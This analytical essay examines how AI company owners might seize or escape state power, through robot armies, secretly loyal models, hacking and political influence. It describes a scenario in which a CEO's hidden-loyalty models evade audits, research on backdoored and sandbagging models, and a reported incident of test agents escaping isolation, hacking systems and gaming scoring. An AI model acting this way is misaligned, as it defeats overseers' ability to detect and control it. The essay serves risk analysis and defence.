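Output of a single product can grow faster than industry as a whole, because manufacturers can convert existing plants to make it. Binder therefore expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, even though overall production would barely have doubled. But his forecast covers a whole economy in which every investor is rushing to fund robots. One company would have to outbid others for machine tools and construction workers, or persuade those companies to work for it.

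The last row comes from Forethought's analysis of whether one company could outproduce the rest of the world. In its example, a company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before a rival's AI catches up, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company's capital would reach $512 trillion in that time if it doubled every month, but only $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. The author would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AI reaches human level, but later came to think it more plausible because a company would probably go through an intelligence explosion in software before it began building.

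A company would need far less industrial capacity to overthrow one government than to outproduce the world. With a few million robots, or even a much smaller number of armed machines, it might seize a capital by surprise. The size of its force would matter more afterwards, when it had to hold cities across a large country against an army with its own factories and allies.

A clever enough AI might also make scale less important. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how a plotter could set up a few automated factories and quickly produce weapons far better than the state's. He says this route relies much more on what superintelligent AI could achieve with limited equipment, and he associates it with the more science-fictional claims about AI. It avoids the years of industrial growth but assumes inventions that nobody can yet describe. New weapons also usually need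 testing, which takes time and can fail.

Even a very capable company would depend on foreign suppliers. Forethought points out that no country can make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output, because essential steps are done in different parts of the world. An American producer cut off from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, would have to redo decades of engineering. A company could stockpile chips before a confrontation, but those chips would have to run its research, factories and robots until it could replace them.

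### What a government could see and stop

Building an industrial base leaves traces at every stage. The company has to acquire land, connect to the power grid and order machinery that other firms also want. Binder expects competition among investors for machines and builders to raise the price of physical goods during a robot boom, so even people who had never heard of the company would notice the increase. A listed company also publishes its investment spending, as the large data-centre builders do now. According to *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), the main obstacle for a company leader acting alone is his own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

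A government could see a robot factory without knowing what it will make, because a plant that supplies warehouses looks much like one that could equip an army until it switches production. Orders for explosives, or for the chemicals and equipment to make them, would be harder to explain, because a maker of household robots has no obvious use for them. Customs officers might also notice a build-up by counting imports of specialised parts and comparing them with the company's sales.

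The greater danger may be a government that sees the build-up and lets it continue. Binder argues that a country that banned automated industry would watch others grow rich and strong with it. A US administration worried about China might therefore welcome a company's robot factories, and officials who wanted limits would have to argue against jobs during the boom, cheaper goods and military strength. Forethought's scenario relies on this kind of delay, because the government does not act until it is worried about monopoly power, and by then the company can build an army.

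Before that point, stopping the company would be fairly easy. Factories, substations and data centres stay in one place, so police could enter them. A court could freeze the company's accounts, and a utility could cut the power. If the state could disable the computers that direct the robots, it would not have to defeat them one by one. Stopping the company would be harder if each robot could work without a connection, if the company had its own power stations, or if it had spread its sites across several countries whose governments did not want to help. It would also be harder once armed machines guarded the sites, because police would have to fight their way in.

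Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also argues that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds. He is a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and is concerned about AI that acts against its owners' wishes. He thinks such AI could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027. On the estimates above, no company could have a large robot industry by then, so an attempt that soon would have to rely on hacking, persuasion or machines that other people had built.

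In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power would be much harder for a rogue AI than many people concerned with AI safety suggest. Human owners would face many of the same physical difficulties. They would have some advantages over a rogue AI, since they can own land, sign contracts and hire lawyers without arousing suspicion, but police can also find and arrest them.

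### What nuclear weapons would change

Nuclear weapons would do little to stop the first attack. They deter foreign governments, which fear losing their cities and forces. A nuclear strike on a company's factory inside the United States would kill American citizens and probably turn many others against the government, so the threat would be hard to believe. Russia's nuclear arsenal likewise did not slow the Wagner column in 2023.

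The weapons would matter more after a company took the capital. The company's leader would control them only if the officers who guard and operate them accepted his orders. If they refused, they could destroy him, but only by doing terrible harm to the country. If they obeyed, foreign governments would be very reluctant to intervene as France did in the Comoros.

A nuclear state could also deter an attack by a foreign company by holding the company's home government responsible and threatening to retaliate against it. The home government would then have a very strong reason to stop the company first. Kokotajlo thinks leaders in the United States and China may come to fear that the other side's AI could dismantle nuclear deterrence. A company would need much more than a large drone factory to do that, because it would have to find or disable weapons that states have spent decades learning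 to hide and protect.

### How close the steps are

Automating AI research is the step closest to what AI can already do, although the tests of late 2026 still showed that models were weak at choosing what to try. The largest companies, at least, could also raise the money. Robot bodies are more advanced than robot skills. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Yet the new training methods have so far produced robots that, according to Binder, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, tasks far simpler than building and maintaining a factory.

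An industrial base that runs without people is much further off, because it needs robots that can repair one another, supply their own parts and cope with whatever goes wrong. The ability to hold a large country after the attack is probably further off still. Forethought describes drones quashing opposition in the capital, but a new ruler would also need to keep food deliveries, power and tax collection going across a country where millions of people might refuse to cooperate. Replacing all those people would take far more automation than making drones does.

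The slow steps are also the easiest to observe. Governments can watch for new plants, rising power use, bulk orders of machine tools and a shrinking human workforce, and they would probably have years to do so. They would find it much harder to learn how capable a company's unreleased AI was, or whose orders it followed. Weapon designs would be harder still to detect, because they could exist only as files in a data centre until a factory began to use them. A government that waited for evidence of weapons might therefore have only weeks or months of warning, the time it takes to convert a plant. To get more, it would need to know in advance how quickly each large robot factory could switch to military production, and who could order the switch.

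## Could an AI company take control of a government's own AI systems?

A company leader would not need robot factories if he could turn the government's own machines against it. Forethought's researchers describe two ways he might do this. The company could supply the government with AI that is secretly loyal to the company's leader, or use its most capable AI to break into military systems and take control of them.

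A secret loyalty achieves little until officials trust the AI with important work, and any inspection before then could reveal it. An intruder doesn't need a government contract, but has to get past the defenders, reach systems that can use force, and keep control while the owners try to shut the intruder out. The intruder would also have to act fast, while a model with a secret loyalty could wait for years.

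*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, lists what a secretly loyal AI would need to cause a catastrophe. It must serve the intended person reliably, without odd behaviour that gives it away. It must hide its loyalty from its developers and overseers, and it must have the ability and the position to do something useful for that person. According to the essay, developers can already make a model reliably loyal, or nearly so, and AI will be capable enough once it can do AI research by itself and so pass on its loyalty. The essay treats concealment as the least certain requirement.

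### A chief executive's quiet takeover

Alex Kastner's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, describes a CEO who uses secretly loyal AI to take control of the United States, starting with a private conversation. Kastner assumes that developers can give AI the goals they choose, but that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. He also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that a power-hungry man runs it. He admits that the two assumptions about goals are in tension, because it is hard to be sure you have given an AI the goals you chose if you can't check them.

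The story begins in July 2027 at an invented company, OpenBrain, which runs hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that outperform any human. The chief executive expects the government to panic soon and push him aside. He has private access to a model that refuses no request and keeps no record of conversations, so he can safely discuss a possibly treasonous plan with it. The plot depends on this unmonitored access, because logs that someone else could read would provide evidence against him from the first day.

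In August the chief executive orders the AI to make the company's future models loyal to him. A few compliant employees widen his access because they believe they are helping with a secret inquiry into spies. AI already does most of the company's research, so hardly anyone is watching. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's rules but serves the chief executive.

Later that year the president puts OpenBrain under a committee of officials and company representatives. This takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then he no longer needs it. The committee relies on Agent-4, which talks ambitious members out of seizing power for themselves and passes its loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5.

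In early 2028 the government uses emergency economic powers to hand the computing capacity of rival American companies to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders distrust OpenBrain's chief executive, and the government lets the rivals' AI systems test Agent-5 for hidden loyalties. The tests miss the hidden loyalty because Agent-5 is much more capable than the systems testing it. If a single test had exposed the loyalty, the plot would probably have ended.

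Government adoption comes last in the scenario. By late 2028, Agent-5 is at work throughout the economy, the civil service and the armed forces. The military is reluctant to put Agent-5 close to weapons, but asks it to develop simpler AI for autonomous weapons. Agent-5 leaves weaknesses in these systems that the Pentagon fails to notice. It also writes the chief executive's speeches and quietly favours him on social media. An ally of his wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive could now stage a coup but sees no need to. He replaces the president's other advisers with his own people until the president is a figurehead, a capture of government so complete that it amounts to overthrow.

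The failure to detect the loyalty has to last the longest of the three conditions. Checks by the company, the committee and the rivals must all miss the loyalty for more than a year, while the models change twice. Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent all this, and more easily than it could prevent AI from developing bad goals of its own.

The political part of the story is also open to doubt. In the LessWrong comments on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader guessed, with little confidence, that subtle manipulation could raise the odds of such a dictatorship at most tenfold, from a very low starting point. The objection is still reasonable, because the chief executive's plan depends on an ally winning an election, and nobody knows how many votes an algorithm can sway.

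A plotter also couldn't tell from the outside whether an AI was serving him or using him and would discard him later. This risk might deter a cautious person, but someone willing to attempt a takeover may not be cautious.

### What experiments have found

A public model has already shown behaviour that resembled a loyalty. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended. Outsiders could spot it partly because it was not hidden.

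Researchers have since deliberately trained hidden loyalties into AI models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open-weight models in three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage, when these would help one politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring out the behaviour, but in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

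Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without examining their internal workings. These audits found nothing, even when the auditor knew that the model might have a secret loyalty and what kind of conversation would bring it out. When the auditor knew which politician the model served, but not what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour, the most successful method worked in only 17 per cent of attempts.

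Checking the training data worked better. When an eighth of the data was tainted, five of the seven examples that an AI monitor rated most worrying were tainted. When about 3 per cent was tainted, one of the three rated most worrying was. A single tainted example would be enough to start an investigation, but the investigator has to see the real data. In Kastner's scenario, the man behind the plot employs the people who are entitled to see that data, and his AI does most of their work.

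Other experiments have had mixed results. In 2025 one team at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four other teams, with differing access to the model and its data, to identify the objective. Three succeeded (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). In a similar contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and the auditors could not reliably tell which ones (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). This matters because an owner might want to conceal how strong his AI is as well as whom it serves.

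*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's behaviour and could make ten guesses after each investigation. One of its guesses was right 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58 per cent of the time with the best additional tool. That tool helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. It hardly helped with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained most strongly not to confess it. The investigator was a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

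Researchers disagree about what auditors should rely on. *AI Integrity* (2026) says that talking to a model is not enough for national security and recommends also inspecting its internal workings and training data. In AuditBench, however, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that relied only on questioning it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) partly explains this result by showing that models with equally strong hidden behaviour can be easy or hard to read from the inside, depending on how researchers trained them. A success rate of 58 per cent therefore applies to one collection of test models and is not the chance of catching a real plotter, who would try to choose a version of the model that is hard to detect.

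Auditors of a real system would have the advantage of being able to guess whom it might serve. The LessWrong essay counts roughly 25 people who deserve priority, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. An auditor could test for loyalty to each person. Lamerton and Roger think this could work if the auditor compared each name with similar ones. But each combination of a name and a trigger needs many test conversations, and the auditor would have to guess the trigger too.

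All of this evidence concerns fairly narrow behaviours, whereas Agent-5 in Kastner's scenario judges for itself when and how to help its master, in any situation, for years. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes it as an open question whether anyone can build such an AI with current methods. Experiments have shown that narrow loyalties are feasible and hard to detect through conversation, but not that a loyalty broad enough for taking over a government would stay hidden.

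### How much governments rely on these companies

A loyal model helps a plotter only if it is deployed in the right place. The best public information comes from the United States, where in July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to supply frontier AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Even so, it did not have four models where it mattered. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research, said in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's.

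The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's AI after a dispute that left officials worried about how much control a supplier could have. About 90 per cent of the classified work had already moved, including everything on Maven, a military data and targeting system from Palantir, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The change took a little over half a year from the breakdown in talks in February. A government can therefore replace a supplier it distrusts, if it has months to do so and the alternatives are about as good.

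The Pentagon's general-purpose portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal already offered Google's Gemini, and it added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Most of the known uses are office work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent that cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, and a chatbot that recruiters use to find out which waiver an applicant needs. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. A disloyal model used for this work could give bad advice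 or slip errors into documents, but it could not order troops to move. Maven is closer to the use of force, and a biased model there could influence what commanders see as a threat.

Civilian government is also adopting AI quickly. Anthropic counts about 500 federal, state and local bodies that use Claude (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026), and use in federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. By late 2026, then, frontier AI had spread widely through American government but had not gained much power to act inside it, and Kastner's scenario requires both.

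### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

An AI company could hack into a government's AI systems without the government first adopting anything, and there is evidence that AI has the skills this requires. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Starting on 8 July, AI agents in the tests reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

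The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

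No company leader ordered the break-in, and it was not a bid for power. The agents were trying to do well on the test, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked together for days on ways to trick the scoring system. The break-in is evidence of what AI can do and of how weakly OpenAI supervised the agents.

The supervision failed in ways that matter for a deliberate plot. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the tests, but they advised that there was no need to stop. The company shut down a compromised system on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. It didn't notice the suspicious activity behind the main incident until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. Kastner's story depends on AI being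 able to do a great deal of forbidden work inside a company before anyone with authority understands it, and that was possible at OpenAI for several weeks. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

However, OpenAI found the activity and told the public two days later, and California has since sued the company over the break-in. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its ordinary products would have caught the agents. If so, they offer some protection against misuse by customers, but less against an executive who can have them turned off.

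The same agents' activity on US government websites was much less serious. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, one agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site for information from its civil rights office. Another used login details it found online to get census data that was already public. Others posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, on an online forum. OpenAI said none of these was a breach, and the agencies found no sign of harm. In a more serious case in June, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health website.

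Taking over a military force would require much more than compromising a public website. An intruder would have to reach separate networks, understand unfamiliar equipment, give commands that it accepts and stop the owners from switching it off. The incidents provide no evidence about most of those steps and are more informative about the weaker parts of government. Experts cited in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) thought that agencies outside national security, which have lower security standards, were at serious risk, though most people interviewed did not think AI agents had made existing security methods obsolete. An attack on tax or benefit systems could badly disrupt a country without giving anyone else control of it.

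### What stands in the way

The usual advice against secret loyalties is to use several suppliers. A plotter at one company would have trouble corrupting its competitors' models, so a government could have models from different companies check one another's work and could investigate when they disagree. This works only while the competitors' models are good enough to understand what they are checking. According to the LessWrong essay, it is more likely than not that one company will eventually pull ahead of the rest and that the check will then fail.

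Splitting the work between suppliers could also make a government feel safer than it is. If three companies each supplied the AI for a third of an army's machines, a disloyal company would control far more than the 10 per cent that Davidson thinks might be enough for a coup. The outcome would depend on whether the other two-thirds could fight back at once, because replacing the supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, would take much too long.

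Keeping military systems off outside networks makes intrusion much harder, but it doesn't remove a loyalty that was already in the model when the government received it. Isolation is also difficult to maintain. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service the company had provided for legitimate work, and military systems also need a way to receive updates and data.

Human commanders are the best protection at present. As long as officers give the orders and soldiers carry them out, a compromised model can mislead them but cannot replace them. Misleading enough of them at the same time would be hard, because they can contact one another and see events for themselves. This protection weakens as militaries add weapons that can operate without a crew, particularly if the same company's AI both controls those weapons and supplies commanders with information.

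Staff at the AI company might also expose a plot, as long as the company still needs many of them. Kastner's chief executive avoids this because AI has replaced most of the researchers and the remaining humans each know very little. OpenAI's missed warnings suggest a more ordinary problem: employees can notice something strange without word of it reaching anyone who understands what it means.

However few people remain involved, the leader still has to tell an AI what he wants. The LessWrong essay argues that defenders should therefore monitor what people ask the AI to do, because they can read those instructions even when they can no longer follow the AI's work. In Kastner's story, a record of the chief executive's conversations in July 2027 would have revealed his plan a month before he acted on it, if he had been unable to delete the record and someone outside his control had been reading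 it.

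## Could AI owners escape state control without using force?

An AI owner who built weapons or planted a secret loyalty could go to prison as soon as anyone found out. He could instead try to gain independence by mostly legal means: selling a government something it cannot do without, paying to elect friendly politicians, moving abroad, or allying with a president.

### A service the state cannot replace

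Starlink became part of Ukraine's defence within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. A deputy prime minister asked Musk on Twitter for terminals, and Musk replied ten hours later that the service was on. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, which its troops used to talk to commanders, fly drones and aim artillery. Poland had bought about half of them and was paying the subscriptions, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

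The investigation also describes Musk cutting the service during a battle. Around 30 September 2022, as Ukrainian forces advanced in the Kherson region, he told a senior engineer to turn off coverage there and in other areas that Russia had seized, according to three people who knew of the order. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said this stopped troops from encircling a Russian position at Beryslav, although Ukraine later retook that town and Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. The account rests on anonymous sources, but if it is right, it is a stronger example of private power than Musk's refusal to switch on coverage in Crimea.

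Musk was supplying terminals for free and had no military contract when he refused the Crimea request (Fortune, 2023). Senator Jack Reed objected that no private citizen should have the last word on US national security, according to another Fortune report (2023). The Pentagon began paying for Ukraine's coverage in mid-2023, under an agreement that the research firm Quilty Space values at $537 million.

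Paying for Starlink did not settle who controlled it. IO+'s *Europe builds its own satellite networks to rival Starlink* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Ukrainian drones were losing their connection at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour, and some crashed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the restriction. Other outlets said the White House was involved, which Trump denied, according to Novelly and Demarest's *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (2026). In a post on 24 October, reproduced in Proto Thema's *Αγωνία στην Ουκρανία μετά την επίθεση Μασκ για το Starlink*, Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using a civilian service for attack drones, and that the US government controls Starshield, the separate government network. But Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink* describes the restrictions as affecting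 Starshield, which would suggest that Washington was responsible. Whoever ordered the restrictions, Ukraine had no quick remedy.

Governments have responded by paying for alternatives to Starlink. Canada is backing the Telesat Lightspeed network with a contract worth CA$2.3 billion, according to Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*. The Finnish firms ICEYE and Nokia are exploring a system with Ukraine's defence ministry and expect to launch its first satellites in 2028. The European Union is building IRIS², a network of 348 satellites, with launches planned from 2029 and services from 2030. Until then Ukraine has few good options. The French company Eutelsat has about 600 satellites, compared with Starlink's 11,000, and has already sold all its capacity over Ukraine. According to Vivdych (2026), in *EU defense commissioner*, the EU's defence commissioner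 expects Ukraine to get access in 2027 to GOVSATCOM, which pools existing European satellites. However, Proto Thema reports that GOVSATCOM cannot be used to control drones.

An owner with this kind of leverage can therefore hurt a dependent state for years, but each time he uses it, he gives other governments a reason to stop depending on him. He also gains only the power to withhold a service, so Musk could cut off Starlink service to Ukrainian units near Kherson but could not order them to retreat.

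AI models currently give their owners less leverage of this kind than Starlink does, because customers can replace the models faster. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models in just over six months, while Europe will need until at least 2030 to replace Starlink. This difference would disappear if one company's AI were so far ahead that no substitute could do the job.

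### Buying influence in elections

In the 2026 US midterm elections, AI money went mainly through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override stricter state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic and from Amodei, who gave $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), Anthropic's own donations went to an affiliated non-profit on condition that it did not spend them on elections.

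Public First put its spending at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The writer Molly White, who runs an independent tracker, counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The groups' own totals presumably include state races and other costs.

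The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the fight that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

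Many of the candidates that AI groups backed in close races also lost. The table combines figures from White's (2026) *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* and *Leading the Future*, her Citation Needed tracker's page on one of the networks.

| Candidate | Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | New York 12th, primary | About $15m for, over $8.1m against | Lost |
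| Darline Graham | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2m for | Lost |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois 2nd, primary | $1.4m for | Lost |
| Mike Rogers | Michigan, Senate | Just over $1m for | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for, in the primary | Lost in November |
| Susan Collins | Maine, Senate | $810,000 for | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for, then $612,000 against | Lost in November |
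| Ashley Hinson | Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for | Lost |
| Roger Marshall | Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for | Lost |
| Ben McAdams | Utah 1st | $1.1m for | Won |

Graham's defeat was the most striking, because Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress, 41 won, but most of them were in safe seats, so the figure shows little about what its money achieved. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which Leading the Future was modelled, also backed mostly favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts 74 wins in the 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 in the 18 competitive ones. The crypto super PAC spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the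 Senate, and he won. White argues that such groups have influence in Congress largely because members fear them, and that members now have less to fear.

Musk spent far more than the AI networks. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, he gave more than $445 million, including $205 million to support Ken Paxton's losing Senate campaign in Texas. That total is about 0.05% of his fortune, and the two AI networks together spent less than OpenAI's average daily revenue. All of them could have spent many times more, but it is doubtful that this would have helped, since the money seems to have provoked opposition in some races. One election is limited evidence, though. The president's party usually loses midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran.

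Donors also cannot count on the candidates they back to support their policies after winning. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams, who was among the winners it spent the most on, called for federal guardrails.

Money is more effective at stopping laws than at passing them. A federal AI law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and a president who will sign it, so a company that wins over 41 senators can block it. In California, opponents of a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth outspent its supporters by 250 to 1, and on election night the measure looked likely to fail. Delay may be enough for an AI owner, because if AI progress sped up greatly, a law passed two years late might come after the company had already become too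 powerful to control.

### Moving out of reach

Próspera, a private town on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt to set up a business-friendly jurisdiction inside an existing state. A 2013 law let its investors write most of their own civil and commercial rules, although Honduran criminal law still applied. The country's congress repealed the law in 2022. Later that year, Próspera's American parent company claimed nearly $11 billion from Honduras, about a third of the country's annual output, before an international tribunal. It kept up the claim after the Honduran supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Although Próspera was meant to depend less on governments, the claim depended on investor protections in a trade treaty signed by the United States and Honduras.

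Attempts to escape state control by moving to sea have fared poorly. In 2019 an American bitcoin investor and his partner lived briefly in a floating cabin off Phuket, in what they believed were international waters. Thailand's navy towed it ashore. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls artificial structures up to 200 nautical miles out. Farther out, a ship needs to fly a country's flag, and any navy may board a ship without one. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began offering data storage beyond the reach of governments on Sealand, an old gun platform off the English coast. It attracted few customers and closed in 2008. An AI data centre would be much harder to run there than HavenCo's storage business, because it needs as much electricity as a town and a steady supply of new chips.

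A friendly small state offers more, since it has real courts, power stations and a seat at the United Nations. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, lived in Dubai and used to say that his company had no headquarters. The United Arab Emirates has no extradition treaty with the United States, yet in 2023 Zhao flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Binance had served American customers and dealt in dollars, so a permanent fight with the US government would have badly damaged its business. Living in Dubai helped Zhao less than the pardon President Trump gave him in 2025.

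AI companies would find it harder to leave than Binance did. American export rules can cover even chips made in Taiwan, because the factories use American technology. US courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls in another country. Europe's AI law applies to any developer that offers its models there, wherever it is based. Moving abroad would not free an American owner from US tax either, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. If a rich citizen renounces citizenship, the government taxes them as if they had sold everything they own the day before. At the 20 per cent federal rate on long-term gains, that could cost Musk up to about $180 billion, and he would have to sell shares or borrow to pay it.

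Police couldn't reach data centres in orbit, but states would still have legal authority over them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and leaves a satellite under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. It would also need launch sites and ground stations on Earth, and factories there to build replacement satellites. 80,000 Hours raises the more distant possibility that the leader in AI might claim resources in space and defend them indefinitely, but says it isn't clear that being first would bring such an advantage.

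Moving abroad can free a company from a country's rules if it can do without that country's market, suppliers and banks. Few companies can do without the American ones. An American owner would gain more from the support of the US government than from moving.

### Allying with a ruler

A head of government can give a company contracts, permits, protection from lawsuits and diplomatic help. The company can provide money, technology and, if it owns a social network, a large audience. This exchange strengthens both against their own rivals. In December 2025 Musk's xAI agreed to bring its Grok chatbot to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador, a few months after President Nayib Bukele's party had abolished presidential term limits. The deal gave the company a national showcase and Bukele a modern service to offer voters.

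Musk's alliance with Trump is the most important case. The US government has about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, and it also defends the company abroad. IO+ reports that when European governments considered reserving radio frequencies for their own satellite firms, the US ambassador to the EU threatened "devastating" measures if their plans harmed Starlink and other American interests.

The alliance broke down publicly in mid-2025, which showed how each side could hurt the other. Musk attacked Trump's spending bill and announced a new political party. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk then said he would retire the SpaceX craft that carries American astronauts, and NASA's lawyers had to consider whether this counted as notice to end the contract. Musk withdrew the threat, and by 2026 he was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on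 Republican candidates.

Such an alliance lets the company capture part of the government, because officials start to treat its interests as the country's. The company also loses some of its independence, because the ruler can take back the favours it has received and rival politicians may punish it when he leaves office. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which partner is behind a decision. In the dispute over Ukraine's drones, they still do not know whether a company chose to restrict a government's ally or the government used the company to do so.

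When an AI company and a president work together, the one who is harder to replace has more bargaining power. That is the president while several companies sell similar AI, because he can switch suppliers but an American company cannot choose a different US government. A company whose AI was far ahead of its rivals' would have the advantage instead. It would lose that advantage if the president obtained AI that obeyed him personally and that he could run without the company's help. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought gives the example of a head of state who has the AI systems in government and the army trained to be loyal to him, and later cancels an election. An owner who foresaw losing his bargaining power this way would have a reason to keep a secret way of controlling the models he supplied.

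### Hadshar's gradual scenario

Hadshar also worries about a future in which company executives end up making the important decisions without anyone seizing power. In this scenario, AI progress speeds up, and a few organisations gain workforces equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of tireless employees, which they use to outmanoeuvre rivals, make deals and turn public opinion against their opponents. AI also replaces most of the staff inside each company, so a handful of people direct all this work.

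In a country like the United States, elections continue. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from the big technology companies, and these systems favour people who approve of the companies. Most voters have no job and live on payments from the state. They elect whoever offers them the most, and they are fairly content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

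In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US president proposes to block a merger that would give a company called Apex AI control of 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI systems. The government's AI council, whose systems run on Apex technology, produces economic models that predict collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger is blocked. Citizens consult their AI advisers, most of which come from the merging companies, and hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the nation. The proposal quietly fails without any break-ins or threats.

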